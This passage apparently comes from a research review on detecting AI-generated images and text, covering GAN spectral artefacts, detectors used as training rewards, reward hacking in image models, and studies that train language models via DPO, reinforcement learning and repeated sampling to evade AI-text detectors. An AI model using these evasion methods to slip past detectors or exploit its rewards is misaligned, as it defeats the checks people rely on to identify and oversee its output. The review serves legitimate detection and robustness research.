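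Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021) cast doubt on that reading in *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*. In three GANs, they kept the training objective and the discriminator the same and changed only the last enlarging step, so that it filled the gaps by copying or averaging neighbouring values instead of inserting zeros. In 22 of the 24 versions, the spectrum roughly matched that of real images. They also found that the published code of Durall and colleagues already used this kind of enlarging step, which was enough to produce the result without the extra loss. According to them, the extra loss supplied no gradient from the spectrum and only rescaled the generator's ordinary loss. The improvement that Durall and colleagues credited to training therefore probably came from the changed enlarging step.

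These results suggest that the GANs' own discriminators hadn't removed the trace because the generators couldn't easily produce output without it. The trace survived training with zeros in the last step, but most versions lost it under the same discriminator when that step used interpolation instead. The proof by Goodfellow and colleagues excludes this limitation by assuming that the generator has enough capacity.

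Chandrasegaran and colleagues also tested a detector of the 2019 kind, trained on faces from the unmodified GANs. It caught between 68% and 99.9% of faces from versions that inserted zeros, but fewer than 0.5% from versions that interpolated. This failure doesn't show that those faces were indistinguishable from photographs, because the detector wasn't trained on images from the modified generators, and one that was might have found other differences. Wang and colleagues' classifier still scored 100% on ProGAN images after blurring, which suggests that those images, at least, differed from photographs in more than their finest details.

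### Adversarial training of diffusion models

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. Their basic training needs no discriminator, but developers often add one later. In *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used one on models that produce pixels directly. These models tend to make images with too little fine detail, a spectral signature opposite to that of the older GANs. Lin and colleagues measured how steeply power falls with frequency. The slope was about 2.19 for real photographs and 2.59 for DeCo, one of the models. Further training with a discriminator brought DeCo's slope to 2.24, closing almost nine-tenths of the gap.

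The discriminator did more than sharpen the images. On a standard measure of the distance between generated and real image collections, the model trained with a discriminator scored 28.6, while a control model given the same extra training without one scored 33.3. When Lin and colleagues sharpened the control model's images with a filter until their spectrum matched, the distance fell only to 32.3. A fixed loss based on visual similarity added fine detail but made the colours duller and the contrast weaker, and the distance rose to 34.1. That resembles displacement, since improving one property with a fixed target made others worse.

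The same method had almost no effect on fine detail in two *latent* diffusion models. These models produce a compressed code that a separate decoder turns into pixels, and the decoder stayed frozen during this training. In one of the models, small changes to the code affected fine detail in the final image 3.5 to 11 times less than direct changes to pixels did. As with the zero-inserting GANs, a discriminator can only remove a signature that the trained part of the generator can change. None of these measurements came from an AI-image detector, so the corrected images may still be easy to identify.

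Developers more often add a discriminator to speed up generation, by training a model to produce its output in one step instead of dozens. These models can still collapse during training. *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (2025) reports that applying adversarial training directly to a diffusion model made it collapse, so the researchers first trained a one-step version with blurry output and started from that. *Stable Audio 3* (2026) uses a similar sequence for sound. *ROAD* (2026) describes changes to the discriminator that make purely adversarial training workable for large text-to-image models.

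### Fixed and retrained rewards for image models

Some recent projects use detectors as rewards in reinforcement learning, and they show in practice how fixed and retrained detectors differ. In *RealGen*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained the open image model FLUX.1-dev against two fixed detectors, along with a reward for matching the prompt. They then scored the images with those two detectors and two others not used in training. The figures are realism scores out of 100, and a higher score means the detector rated the images as more like real photographs.

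| Detector | In the reward? | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic-Chat | Yes | 40.9 | 70.6 |
| OmniAID | Yes | 21.3 | 37.9 |
| Effort | No | 14.9 | 31.7 |
| GPT-5 with instructions | No | 43.0 | 92.8 |

The improvement carried over to the two detectors not used in the reward, so the model hadn't just learned the quirks of the two that were. When GPT-5 had to pick the more realistic of two images, it chose the trained model's image over a real photograph 43% of the time, up from 13%. Ye and colleagues take this as evidence of general realism. But the images still averaged only 32 with Effort, or 38 when a language model also rewrote the prompts. All four detectors were also fixed, so one retrained on the new images might be much better at telling them from photographs. Detectors can score the same generator very differently. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 scored 75.6 with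 Forensic-Chat and 5.7 with Effort.

Other kinds of fixed reward can also be exploited. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined rewards for beauty, human preference and agreement with the prompt, and found that training against each produced images that scored highly despite unrealistic artefacts.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, retrained the reward model instead. They compared the average score of the generated images with that of a set of high-quality reference images. If the generated images scored higher, the researchers took this as a warning that training was exploiting the reward and retrained the reward model to tell the two sets apart. The retrained detector in the worked example makes the same correction when the rate falls below 50%. When the reward was based on human preferences, judges preferred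 the resulting images to those from a fixed-reward method in 70% of comparisons.

A discriminator can make a model's output resemble only whatever its developers present as real. In that study, the reference images came from Qwen-Image, another AI model, so at equilibrium the generator would match Qwen-Image, whose pictures scored only 17 with Effort in the tests by Ye and colleagues.

Retraining the discriminator also changes the reward during training. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, a 2025 study of live music-making with AI, found that this destabilised learning, so the researchers had to adapt the timing of the discriminator's updates.

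### Whether detectors still work on current images

Detectors can still identify images from many current generators, but their success depends heavily on their training images. *GenShield* (2026) reports a mean accuracy of 94.9% on a benchmark of mostly older generators, including ProGAN and DALL-E 2. *SSAFE* (2026) trained one detector design on several datasets and tested each version on 28 recent generators. The version trained on 288,000 images made with two generation methods caught 72.7% of GPT-Image-1 pictures. A version trained on 10,000 images from eight methods caught 94.2% and correctly accepted 98.3% of real photographs.

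Images that people share as evidence of news events are harder for detectors to classify. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images of this kind and 638 genuine photographs of related subjects. All ten specialised detectors did worse than their averages on other benchmarks, and at least three-quarters of the detectors classified 37% of the AI images as real.

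The generators may still leave signatures, though. Some of the images are real photographs with small edits, which give a detector much less evidence. People who spread fakes can also choose the most convincing one from many attempts, as Wang and colleagues warned in 2019. Even a generator whose images are usually easy to detect can produce a few that pass.

### Why early language GANs fell short

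Researchers tried the same approach on text before today's chatbots existed. Ordinary language models learn to continue human text, but in use they have to continue their own, and some researchers blamed this mismatch for poor writing. A GAN avoids the mismatch because its generator trains on its own output. But the discriminator's gradient can't pass directly through the generator's choice of words.

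Caccia, Caccia and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, concluded that this difficulty did more harm than the mismatch, and that many reports of progress had measured the quality of the sentences but not their variety. A generator can score well on quality by writing a narrow range of safe sentences, which is a mild form of mode collapse. An ordinary language model can make the same trade if its temperature is lowered, which makes it favour the most probable words more strongly. At low temperatures, ordinary models beat the GANs when judged on quality alone. When Caccia and colleagues compared quality and variety together, the ordinary models were ahead across the whole range of temperatures. They were also easier to train and took less computation to train.

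A later system, ScratchGAN, narrowed the gap. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) reports that ScratchGAN did slightly better than an ordinary model on one measure that combines quality and variety, though the ordinary model's text appeared more varied on another measure. ScratchGAN's text was somewhat more consistent across a whole passage but somewhat less consistent from one word to the next.

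## Experiments that train language models against a fixed text detector

GANs had worked poorly for text, and later researchers took a simpler approach: they started with a language model that already wrote fluently and trained it on the scores of a detector that they left unchanged. Nicks and colleagues compare their version to a single round of generator improvement in a GAN. A fixed detector's scores can't show when a model has gone past the human level, so it matters where the model ends up relative to that level and whether other detectors can still recognise its text.

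### The first systematic test

Nicks and colleagues began with the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They gave it the opening words of web pages and had it write two continuations of each. A detector scored both, and the continuation that scored as more human became the preferred text in a DPO pair. Training directly on the detector's scores had worked much worse in their trials. They repeated this process with ten detectors, six open and four commercial, and tried three strengths of KL penalty for each.

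They also measured how well each trained model still predicted human web text. The original model had a perplexity of 8.7 on this text, and a rise would suggest that training had damaged the model. For each detector, they kept the model it detected least well among those whose perplexity had risen by no more than 1.

One target was RoBERTa-large, a classifier that OpenAI trained on GPT-2 output. Its AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.63, while perplexity rose only to 9.0. When Nicks and colleagues allowed a larger rise in perplexity, the AUROC fell to 0.30.

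The effect was larger by the measure that matters to a school. In another experiment, researchers trained a small chat model, Zephyr, to write stories that the commercial detector Originality would rate as human. They then ran a second round of training with the same detector, using new pairs of stories written by the trained model.

| Model | Originality's AUROC | AI stories caught at a 1% false positive rate |
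|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.94 | 89% |
| After one round | 0.85 | 32% |
| After two rounds | 0.71 | 23% |

After one round, the AUROC still looked respectable, but the detector missed two-thirds of the stories.

The effect of training also carried over to other kinds of writing. Nicks and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama 2 on pairs of general assistant answers, then asked it for essays. RoBERTa-large's AUROC on those essays fell from 0.83 before training to 0.43 after. Training on essays lowered it further, to 0.26.

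After training, longer passages didn't help the detector much. Doubling the length of the text raised RoBERTa-large's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.92 before training, but only from 0.63 to 0.67 afterward. This is consistent with the theorem that more text makes any remaining difference easier to detect, which assumes the best possible detector. Training had removed most of the evidence that this classifier used, so longer passages gave it little additional evidence. A detector that used other evidence might still have gained from the extra length.

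### What an AUROC below 0.5 means

An AUROC of 0.30 disguises the model's text less well than one of 0.50, because anyone who knew about the training could reverse RoBERTa-large's classifications and get 0.70. This is an example of displacement, because the training replaced one signature, a score that was too machine-like, with another, a score that is too human.

If the scores of human and AI texts follow bell curves of equal width, the fall in AUROC from 0.84 to 0.30 means that the average AI score moved from about 1.4 standard deviations above the human average to about 0.7 below it. Somewhere in between, the two curves coincided and the detector could do no better than chance. Past that point, the fixed detector still gave higher rewards to text that it scored as more human.

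A reversed detector would have limited use because it would not flag ordinary AI text. A school could instead flag both unusually high and unusually low scores, but it would have to split the false positives it allows between the two ends, so it would catch fewer texts at each.

### How training against one detector affects others

*Transfer* is the effect that training against one detector has on other detectors. It matters because a person who wants to evade detection often doesn't know which detector a reader will use. Nicks and colleagues measured it by running every detector in a group on each trained model's output. The table gives AUROCs for the original model and four of the trained ones. The log probability and log rank detectors measure how predictable each word is. DetectGPT and DetectLLM rephrase a passage slightly and measure how much its predictability changes.

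| Scoring detector | Original model | Trained against RoBERTa-large | Trained against log probability | Trained against log rank | Trained against DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Log probability | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Log rank | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| DetectGPT | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
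| DetectLLM | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.54 |

Training a model to evade one detector tends to defeat others that work in similar ways. Training against DetectGPT also defeated DetectLLM, for example, but it left RoBERTa-large slightly better at detection than before. The training probably removed the difference that DetectGPT scored but never penalised another one, already present in the original model's text, that RoBERTa-large was still using.

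The results for commercial detectors were just as uneven. Training against Originality lowered its AUROC from 0.99 to 0.62 and RoBERTa-large's from 0.84 to 0.64. Nicks and colleagues found this unsurprising because Originality uses a similar kind of classifier. Training against Sapling barely changed its AUROC (0.75 to 0.74). GPTZero and Winston were already close to chance on the original model's text, with AUROCs of 0.57 and 0.53, so they detected little difference that training could remove. Training against Winston still lowered its AUROC to 0.20, which means it usually rated the model's text as more human than human-written text.

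Nicks and colleagues noticed that training against detectors that were harder to beat transferred better to other detectors. Log probability and Winston were easy to beat, but after training against them, the median AUROCs across their groups of detectors were still 0.74 and 0.78. RoBERTa-large, log rank and Originality were harder to beat, with final AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.63, but training against them lowered the medians to between 0.60 and 0.65. The proposed explanation is that a strong detector relies on features that any accurate detector would use, so a model can beat it only by changing those features.

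It is plausible that training against a harder-to-beat detector transfers better to other detectors, but the evidence is weak. Training against DetectGPT lowered its AUROC to 0.47 and still transferred well to the group as a whole. Sapling was the hardest detector to beat, but the model trained against it was almost as detectable as the original, with a median of 0.74 compared with 0.75. A detector might resist training because it uses deep features of the text, or merely because its scores give the model little to learn from.

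### Over-optimisation

The same experiments show how a model loses fluency and coherence as it moves further from its starting point. Nicks and colleagues trained three models against RoBERTa-large with different KL penalties, then asked GPT-4 whether the trained model's text or the original model's text was more fluent and coherent.

| KL penalty | RoBERTa-large's AUROC | Perplexity on human text | GPT-4 prefers the trained model |
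|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.84 | 8.7 | – |
| Strong | 0.71 | 8.9 | 54.6% |
| Medium | 0.62 | 9.0 | 52.1% |
| Weak | 0.28 | 11.7 | 41.1% |

Up to a point, the text became harder to detect without looking worse to GPT-4. After that, over-optimisation made the writing worse even as the text's detector score kept improving.

Training against GPTZero produced an extreme case. Under the weakest penalty, perplexity reached 29.8, and one sample began like a neuroscience abstract but went on to say that two lost British battalions at Singapore "fell foul of Zener Cards". GPTZero gave this model the most human scores of the three. The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper's GPTZero figures conflict. The AUROC is 0.57 both before and after training in the transfer results, but between 0.06 and 0.16 in the results that accompany these samples.

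Human readers judged the trained model's text more harshly than GPT-4 did. Nicks and colleagues showed people 182 pairs of texts, one from the original model and one from the model trained against Originality. Readers chose the original model's text 61% of the time, but the two readers of a pair disagreed in 40% of cases, so quality had dropped, though not obviously.

### Human writing as the target

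A developer can also train a model towards human examples without using a detector's score. *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* describes such an experiment with two small chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. The researchers paired BBC news articles with articles the models had written under the same headlines, then trained the models with DPO, using the human article as the preferred text. They did the same with scientific abstracts.

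They chose one set of pairs at random. For the other, they trained a simple classifier on countable features such as word length, vocabulary variety and the share of nouns, found the ten features it relied on most, and picked pairs that differed strongly on them.

Both methods made Llama's news articles much harder for existing detectors to catch. At a 5% false positive rate, the detector MAGE caught 99.7% of the articles before Llama was trained, 5.7% after training with random pairs, and 17.6% after training with selected pairs. The most robust detector was Radar, which had been developed alongside a paraphrasing model trained to evade it. At a 1% false positive rate, Radar's detection rate fell from 93% to 62% with random pairs and to 32% with selected pairs.

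The articles hadn't become much more like human writing overall, though. The researchers compared all the countable features together using a statistic called Pillai's trace, which here runs from 0 (no separation between two groups) to 1 (complete separation). It was 0.763 before training, 0.764 after training on random pairs and 0.714 after training on selected pairs. Some features moved towards the human pattern while others moved away. With selected pairs, the divergence between human and Llama articles in vocabulary variety, measured over 100-word stretches, fell from 0.41 to 0.05, but the divergence in lexical density, the share of words that carry content, rose from 0.10 to 0.45.

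Another test helps explain this. When the researchers removed the ten most informative features from their simple classifier, its accuracy fell by only about one percentage point, because the remaining features carried nearly the same information. If a signature is spread over many properties, training on a few of them will leave many others that a detector can use.

People's judgements didn't match the detectors' either. Readers saw pairs of articles and picked the one they thought an AI had written. Before training, the majority vote of five readers identified Llama's article in 52% of pairs, which is close to guessing. After training on selected pairs, the figure rose to 70%. For Gemma, it fell from 79% to 65%. Individual readers often disagreed, and each figure rests on only 100 pairs, but the Llama result suggests that a text can fool more detectors without being more like human writing.

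The outcome also depended on the genre. A RoBERTa classifier that the researchers had trained on their own material began with a perfect F1 score, a combined measure of accuracy, on both news articles and abstracts. After the models trained on random pairs, its score fell to 0.52 on Llama's news articles but only to 0.99 on Llama's abstracts. By this detector's measure, the training had erased or displaced the signature in the news articles.

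### Models trained to rewrite

Other researchers have trained models to rewrite existing AI text. The reward is again a detector's score, but the rewrite must also keep the original meaning, so checking for lost meaning is another way to measure how much the training harms the output.

In *AuthorMist*, David and Gervais (2025) trained six copies of a small model, each against a different detector. To test the copies, they had them rewrite 300 short AI-written news texts several times, kept the best-scoring rewrites, and checked those with all six detectors. In the table, a text passes if the detector labels it human at its usual threshold.

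| Training detector | Its AUROC before | Its AUROC after | Rewrites that pass it | Average pass rate over all six detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 1.00 | 0.79 | 92% | 73% |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa detector | 0.62 | 0.77 | 96% | 32% |
| Hello SimpleAI | 0.59 | 0.09 | 98% | 41% |
| Sapling | 0.98 | 0.12 | 98% | 71% |
| Originality | 1.00 | 0.80 | 94% | 95% |
| Winston | 0.95 | 0.39 | 100% | 84% |

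Every copy evaded its own detector at the usual threshold, but average pass rates across all six detectors ranged from 32% to 95%. The AUROCs differed widely even where pass rates were high. When a rewrite was paired with a human text, Hello SimpleAI and Sapling scored the rewrite as more human-like about nine times in ten, so reversing their verdicts would identify it correctly that often. GPTZero and Originality still scored the rewrite as more AI-like in about four out of five pairs. Their scores for the rewrites fell below the usual threshold, but most human texts scored lower still, so a lower threshold would have caught some of the rewrites that passed.

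Rewriting by the copy trained against GPTZero made the AI texts easier for the OpenAI detector to identify. At its usual threshold, the detector classified all of the original texts as human but only 19% of the rewrites, and its AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.98. The rewrites therefore contained a signature that the original texts had barely shown. Training against GPTZero may not have caused all of this. A copy trained to paraphrase without any detector's score also raised the OpenAI detector's AUROC, to 0.95, so rewriting by a small model seems to leave detectable marks even without that training.

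*StealthRL* (Ranganath and Ramesh, 2026) used two detectors in the reward, OpenAI's RoBERTa-large and Fast-DetectGPT, and kept two others, Binoculars and MAGE, for testing. The evaluation used 14,656 AI texts, each rewritten once. At a 1% false positive rate, the four detectors caught an average of 45% of the original texts, 28% after an ordinary paraphrase, and 2.4% after a StealthRL rewrite. Detection also fell for the two test detectors, from 37% to 0.2% for Binoculars and from 84% to 9% for MAGE.

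This is the strongest evidence of transfer in these studies, but the AUROCs give a different picture of what had happened to the text.

| Detector | In the reward? | AUROC on original AI text | AUROC on rewrites | AUROC if reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | Yes | 0.806 | 0.691 | – |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Yes | 0.661 | 0.089 | 0.911 |
| Binoculars | No | 0.705 | 0.055 | 0.945 |
| MAGE | No | 0.983 | 0.891 | – |

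After training, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars scores separated the rewrites from human text better than before, but in the opposite direction. Ranganath and Ramesh nevertheless describe both detectors as close to random chance. By the earlier limit on AUROC, a value of 0.945 requires a total variation distance of at least 0.67 between the rewrites and human text. The rewrites were therefore far from human writing, even though Binoculars, used normally, caught almost none of them.

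The likely reason is that the rewrites had become too surprising. Their perplexity under GPT-2 averaged 149, compared with 27 for the original texts. Training against Fast-DetectGPT rewarded unpredictable wording, and Binoculars also relies on predictability, which would explain why the two detectors' performance fell together. An AI judge rated the quality of the rewrites at 2.5 out of 5, against 3.8 for ordinary paraphrases. A model that checks whether two texts imply each other scored the rewrites 0.32, against 0.97 for the paraphrases, so many of the rewrites had probably changed the meaning.

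Ranganath and Ramesh released their StealthRL model, and Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested it on 256 AI passages with two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*. It didn't achieve a worthwhile balance between looking human and keeping the meaning with either detector. A different method, which rewrites text with a lightly adapted base model, did much better, so commercial detectors can be fooled. StealthRL probably did poorly because the two detectors it was trained against were poor stand-ins for GPTZero and Pangram.

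### Training with a limit on lost meaning

Ranganath and Ramesh added a small reward for preserving meaning, but the model could give up that reward for a better detector score. In *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), Wang, Shen and colleagues instead trained their model to make its rewrites look as human as possible while keeping their average similarity to the original texts above a set minimum. During training, the weight on similarity increased whenever the average dropped below that minimum and decreased when the average was above it.

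When only the MAGE detector's score counted, 90% of rewrites passed it, compared with 73% when rewrites also had to stay close to the original meaning. This limit also allows a fair comparison with ordinary paraphrases, which were just as close to the originals.

| Detector | Original AI text that passes | Ordinary paraphrases that pass | Trained rewrites that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE (used in training) | 1% | 3% | 73% |
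| RoBERTa | 32% | 47% | 58% |
| Radar | 28% | 26% | 36% |
| Binoculars | 47% | 74% | 92% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 53% | 74% | 91% |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that the rewrites did better than the original text on every detector. Much of this improvement didn't depend on training against a detector (middle column). On Binoculars, ordinary paraphrasing accounts for 27 of the 45 percentage points of improvement. Training added 70 points on the detector that supplied the reward and between 10 and 18 on the others.

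Each model also did best against the detector used as its reward. Wang and colleagues trained a second model against Radar and tested both models on a benchmark called RAID. Of the texts rewritten by the first model, 86% passed MAGE and 65% passed Radar. For the second model, the figures were 19% and 95%. The two models were also trained on different texts, which may explain part of the gap, but such a large reversal suggests that each learned to beat a particular detector more than to write like a person.

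Radar was also the detector StealthRL did worst against in the same study. It classified 28% of the original AI texts as human but only 1% of StealthRL's rewrites, so the rewriting made AI text easier for Radar to detect.

### A contest with unseen detectors

Researchers who choose their own test detectors may choose ones that resemble the training detector. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) describes an annual contest that avoids this problem. One group of teams builds detectors, and another group, at a partner event called ELOQUENT, supplies texts meant to make those detectors fail. The second group can't use the detectors during training.

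*Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (Tommasel and Rodriguez, 2026) describes SHADE, the team's entry. The team built a smaller version of one of the best detectors from the 2025 contest to stand in for the hidden detectors. This stand-in had an F1 score of 99% on the 2025 contest's validation texts. The team then used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.2 3B, a small chat model, with a higher reward for texts that the stand-in classified as human.

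Before training, the stand-in detector passed one of 66 test texts (1.5%). Afterwards it passed 65 (98.5%), but SHADE wrote up to ten versions of each text and stopped when the stand-in gave one a sufficiently human score. With a single attempt, 39 of the 66 texts passed (59.1%). If every attempt had an independent 59.1% chance, five attempts would produce at least one success about 99% of the time. Training therefore brought the pass rate to 59.1%, and using the detector to select among repeated attempts raised it to 98.5%. These percentages are rough because there were only 66 texts.

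The winning texts were shorter, simpler and more repetitive.

| Property | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 551 | 374 |
| Distinct words as a share of all words | 47.8% | 41.4% |
| Repeated two-word sequences | 13.8% | 22.3% |
| Repeated three-word sequences | 4.3% | 10.6% |

The fall in distinct words is striking because shorter texts normally repeat fewer words. Tommasel and Rodriguez conclude that high evasion doesn't necessarily mean more human-like writing. The table includes no human texts for comparison, so it doesn't show which properties moved away from human levels. But a reader could use any of these changes to tell SHADE's output from the original model's.

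The results here also depended on the strength of the KL penalty. Without one, full training made the model repeat the same token over and over. Doubling the penalty from its best setting cut the pass rate from 98.5% to 80.3%. A lighter method, which trains only a small set of added weights, had a pass rate of just 9.1% with the penalty that had worked best for full training, probably because the model had barely changed from its starting point.

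The fully trained version of SHADE came sixth in the contest, and a second entry, which used the lighter method without a penalty, came seventh. They had passed the stand-in detector 98.5% and 80.3% of the time, but their contest scores were nearly the same, at 0.320 and 0.338, where lower is better. Most of the first entry's advantage from training disappeared when other detectors scored the texts. Tommasel and Rodriguez suggest that the model had learned to exploit the stand-in and had not acquired general properties of human writing.

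### Whether detection is unsolvable in practice

Nicks and colleagues conclude from their experiments that reliable detection "may be unsolvable in practical settings". They argue that anyone can use a new detector's scores to train a model that evades it, so the detector's developers would need another one, which would fail in the same way. They add that the training is cheap, and theirs cost a few hundred dollars.

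The first step is well supported, since most of the detectors in these studies lost much of their power when a model trained against them. These included commercial services whose inner workings the researchers couldn't see. Radar had held up well against models trained on other targets, but it classified 95% of rewrites as human-written once its output was used as the reward. Its developers had trained it against an opposing model, but like the other detectors, it no longer changed after release.

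Training against one detector helps a model evade the detector a reader uses only if the trainer has access to that detector or the evasion transfers to it. Transfer was strong in some cases, such as the model copy trained against Originality in David and Gervais's study and StealthRL's effect on MAGE. In others it was weak or even negative. StealthRL did poorly against GPTZero and Pangram and made texts easier for Radar to catch, and SHADE finished in the middle of a contest after almost completely defeating the detector it was trained against. A detector can therefore remain useful if its scores are hard to obtain and it relies on different evidence from public detectors.

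Nicks and colleagues considered restricting access to detectors, but pointed out that this would inconvenience legitimate users and hurt companies that sell detectors to the public. They also considered reporting only a verdict of "AI" or "human". This would make each query less useful for training, but it would hide how confident the detector was, which a teacher needs to know before accusing a student. Another option is to use several dissimilar detectors, but this can produce more false positives. If a flag from either of two detectors counts, and each has a 1% false positive rate, together they could wrongly flag up to 2% of honest essays. An opponent could also train against several detectors at once, which Tommasel and Rodriguez propose as a next step.

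None of these studies trained against Pangram or against the large language models that Desai and colleagues used as readers in late 2026, so training against the strongest current detectors remains untested. The argument that detection is impossible also assumes that the detector stays fixed after a model is trained to evade it. In practice, the detector's developers can collect the new model's output and train on it. Nicks and colleagues expect this to lead to an endless cycle, but detection is not impossible if each side can keep responding to the other. Establishing impossibility would require showing that a detector still fails after being retrained on the evading model's output, and none of these studies tested that.

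## Experiments that look again with a different detector or more text

A model that has learned to evade one detector may still have a signature that another detector can find, or one that becomes clear only across many texts. The experiments with fixed detectors did not rule out either possibility. Several groups have since tested evasive text with detectors that use other evidence, retrained detectors on that text, or pooled many documents from one source.

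### Training against a detector of writing style

A *style representation* is a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers, which works like a position on a map. Training moves texts by the same author closer together and texts by different authors further apart, whatever their topics, so one person's posts about football and tax should end up closer together than two people's posts about the same match. Developers train these networks on human authors, but the networks also separate text written by language models from text written by people.

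Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, tested a detector built this way, called StyleDetect. It receives 100 examples of AI text and scores a new text by how close its style is to theirs. The researchers then repeated the DPO training of Nicks and colleagues on three open chat models, using replies to Reddit comments. The table gives average AUROCs on new replies. SemDetect, a comparison detector, measures closeness in meaning instead of style.

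| Detector used in training | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | SemDetect | StyleDetect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| StyleDetect | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

Training against Fast-DetectGPT defeated it and the similar Binoculars but hardly affected StyleDetect. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.35, but reversing its scores would bring it back to 0.65, so they held as much information as before. The replies went from slightly too predictable to slightly too surprising, while their style barely changed.

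Training against StyleDetect itself also left its AUROC at 0.96. By the definitions used here, this signature was retained if the training actually put pressure on it, which is uncertain. The other detectors' scores barely moved either, so the models may have changed very little. DPO learns only from the differences between two replies, and if both have nearly the same machine-like style, the pair contains little information about how to lose it. Rivera Soto and colleagues report only one training setup, and they don't show results for a range of KL penalties or how the style score changed during training. They didn't try reinforcement learning, which can use the size of a score as well as which reply scored higher.

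Rivera Soto and colleagues offer a different explanation, arguing that "not machine-like" is an ill-posed goal because human writing has no single style. A model can stop using "testament" and "crucial" without getting closer to how a particular teenager or retired engineer writes. StyleDetect's network learned to tell individual people apart, so it can distinguish a real person's combination of habits from text that merely lacks some machine habits.

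This is a good account of what a fixed detector leaves out, but it doesn't apply to every detector. In GAN theory, a discriminator that keeps learning leads the generator to the whole range of human writing, including the teenager's and the engineer's, without anyone specifying an author.

Rewriting the text after generation did little better. Paraphrasing with GPT-4o-mini lowered Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.71 to 0.59, but StyleDetect's rose from 0.98 to 0.99. Asking GPT-4o-mini to imitate a particular person left StyleDetect's at 0.98. TinyStyler, a small model built to transfer writing style, reduced StyleDetect's AUROC to 0.87 but raised Binoculars' from 0.79 to 0.92.

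### Whether the hundred examples explain the result

StyleDetect had an advantage in these tests because it was given 100 examples from the original version of the model under test, while Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars were given none. Rivera Soto and colleagues chose this design to test whether training had moved a model away from its own earlier style. A teacher checking an essay usually doesn't know which model might have written it.

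SemDetect is one control for this advantage. It had the same 100 examples, but its AUROC was only 0.64 to 0.67 in the training experiments, so the examples alone don't explain StyleDetect's success.

An appendix reports results for examples from a different model. They are scored with a stricter version of AUROC that counts only thresholds with a false positive rate of up to 1%. A score of 1 is still perfect, and about 0.5 is no better than guessing.

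| Model that wrote the tested text | Examples from Qwen3-8B | Examples from Qwen3-14B | Examples from Mistral-Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Switching between the Qwen and Mistral families lowers the score by only 0.04 to 0.06, so these models share much of their style. But this control used ordinary output, not text from models trained to evade detection, and all three models are small. The control makes the main result more believable but doesn't reproduce it under realistic conditions.

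Other style detectors have transferred less well. *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?* (Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) trained a style network to separate AI text from human text instead of one author from another. The network caught 94% of AI texts on the benchmark that supplied its training data and 98% on a separate collection of academic abstracts, but only 4% on a third collection, M4. Sandhan and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, which included abstracts but little of the informal, messy writing in M4.

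### Imitating one person

If AI text is detectable because it lacks a particular human style, then giving it one should defeat StyleDetect. Rivera Soto and colleagues tested this by training a model to rewrite AI text in a chosen person's style, using samples of that person's writing. They then trained the model to favour rewrites that looked human to a detector, which they had trained on the model's own output. The detector could therefore learn patterns specific to that model, as a GAN's discriminator does, although it went through only one round.

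The rewrites had the flaws of casual human writing. An AI review that praised a blender for blending smoothies "to perfection" was rewritten to praise the smoothies' "perfect consistancy". On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, the rewrites scored 0.85 against the originals, compared with 0.93 for ordinary paraphrases, so imitating human writing made them somewhat less faithful to the originals.

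All nine detectors, including three versions of StyleDetect, performed close to chance when given a single rewritten text. This supports the explanation about missing targets, but even a single rewrite may still carry the signature. None of the detectors had trained on the final rewrites, and StyleDetect's 100 examples came from ordinary AI text.

### How many documents restore detection

A theorem discussed earlier implies that any remaining difference becomes detectable with enough independent text. Rivera Soto and colleagues tested this by averaging each detector's scores over a group of documents and reporting the best detector for each group size.

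Rewritten blog posts became detectable with about five documents, while Reddit comments stayed hard to detect with up to about 50. Amazon reviews were also hard to detect, although the rewriting model had trained only on Reddit. The researchers attribute the easier detection of blog posts to their more formal style. In a repeat with three newer models, the strict AUROC on rewritten blog posts was 0.59 for one post, 0.87 for five, 0.98 for ten and 1.00 for 25. It was only 0.68 for ten Reddit comments and 0.62 for ten Amazon reviews.

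These documents are very short. Before rewriting, the AI comments averaged 58 tokens and the blog posts 104. Fifty comments therefore contain roughly 2,900 tokens, about as many as one long essay, and five blog posts contain about 500. However, a long essay may not be as informative as 50 separate comments. In a test on 250 essays, one version of the rewriting method was perfectly detectable from three paragraphs, while another still had a strict AUROC of only 0.74 with five paragraphs.

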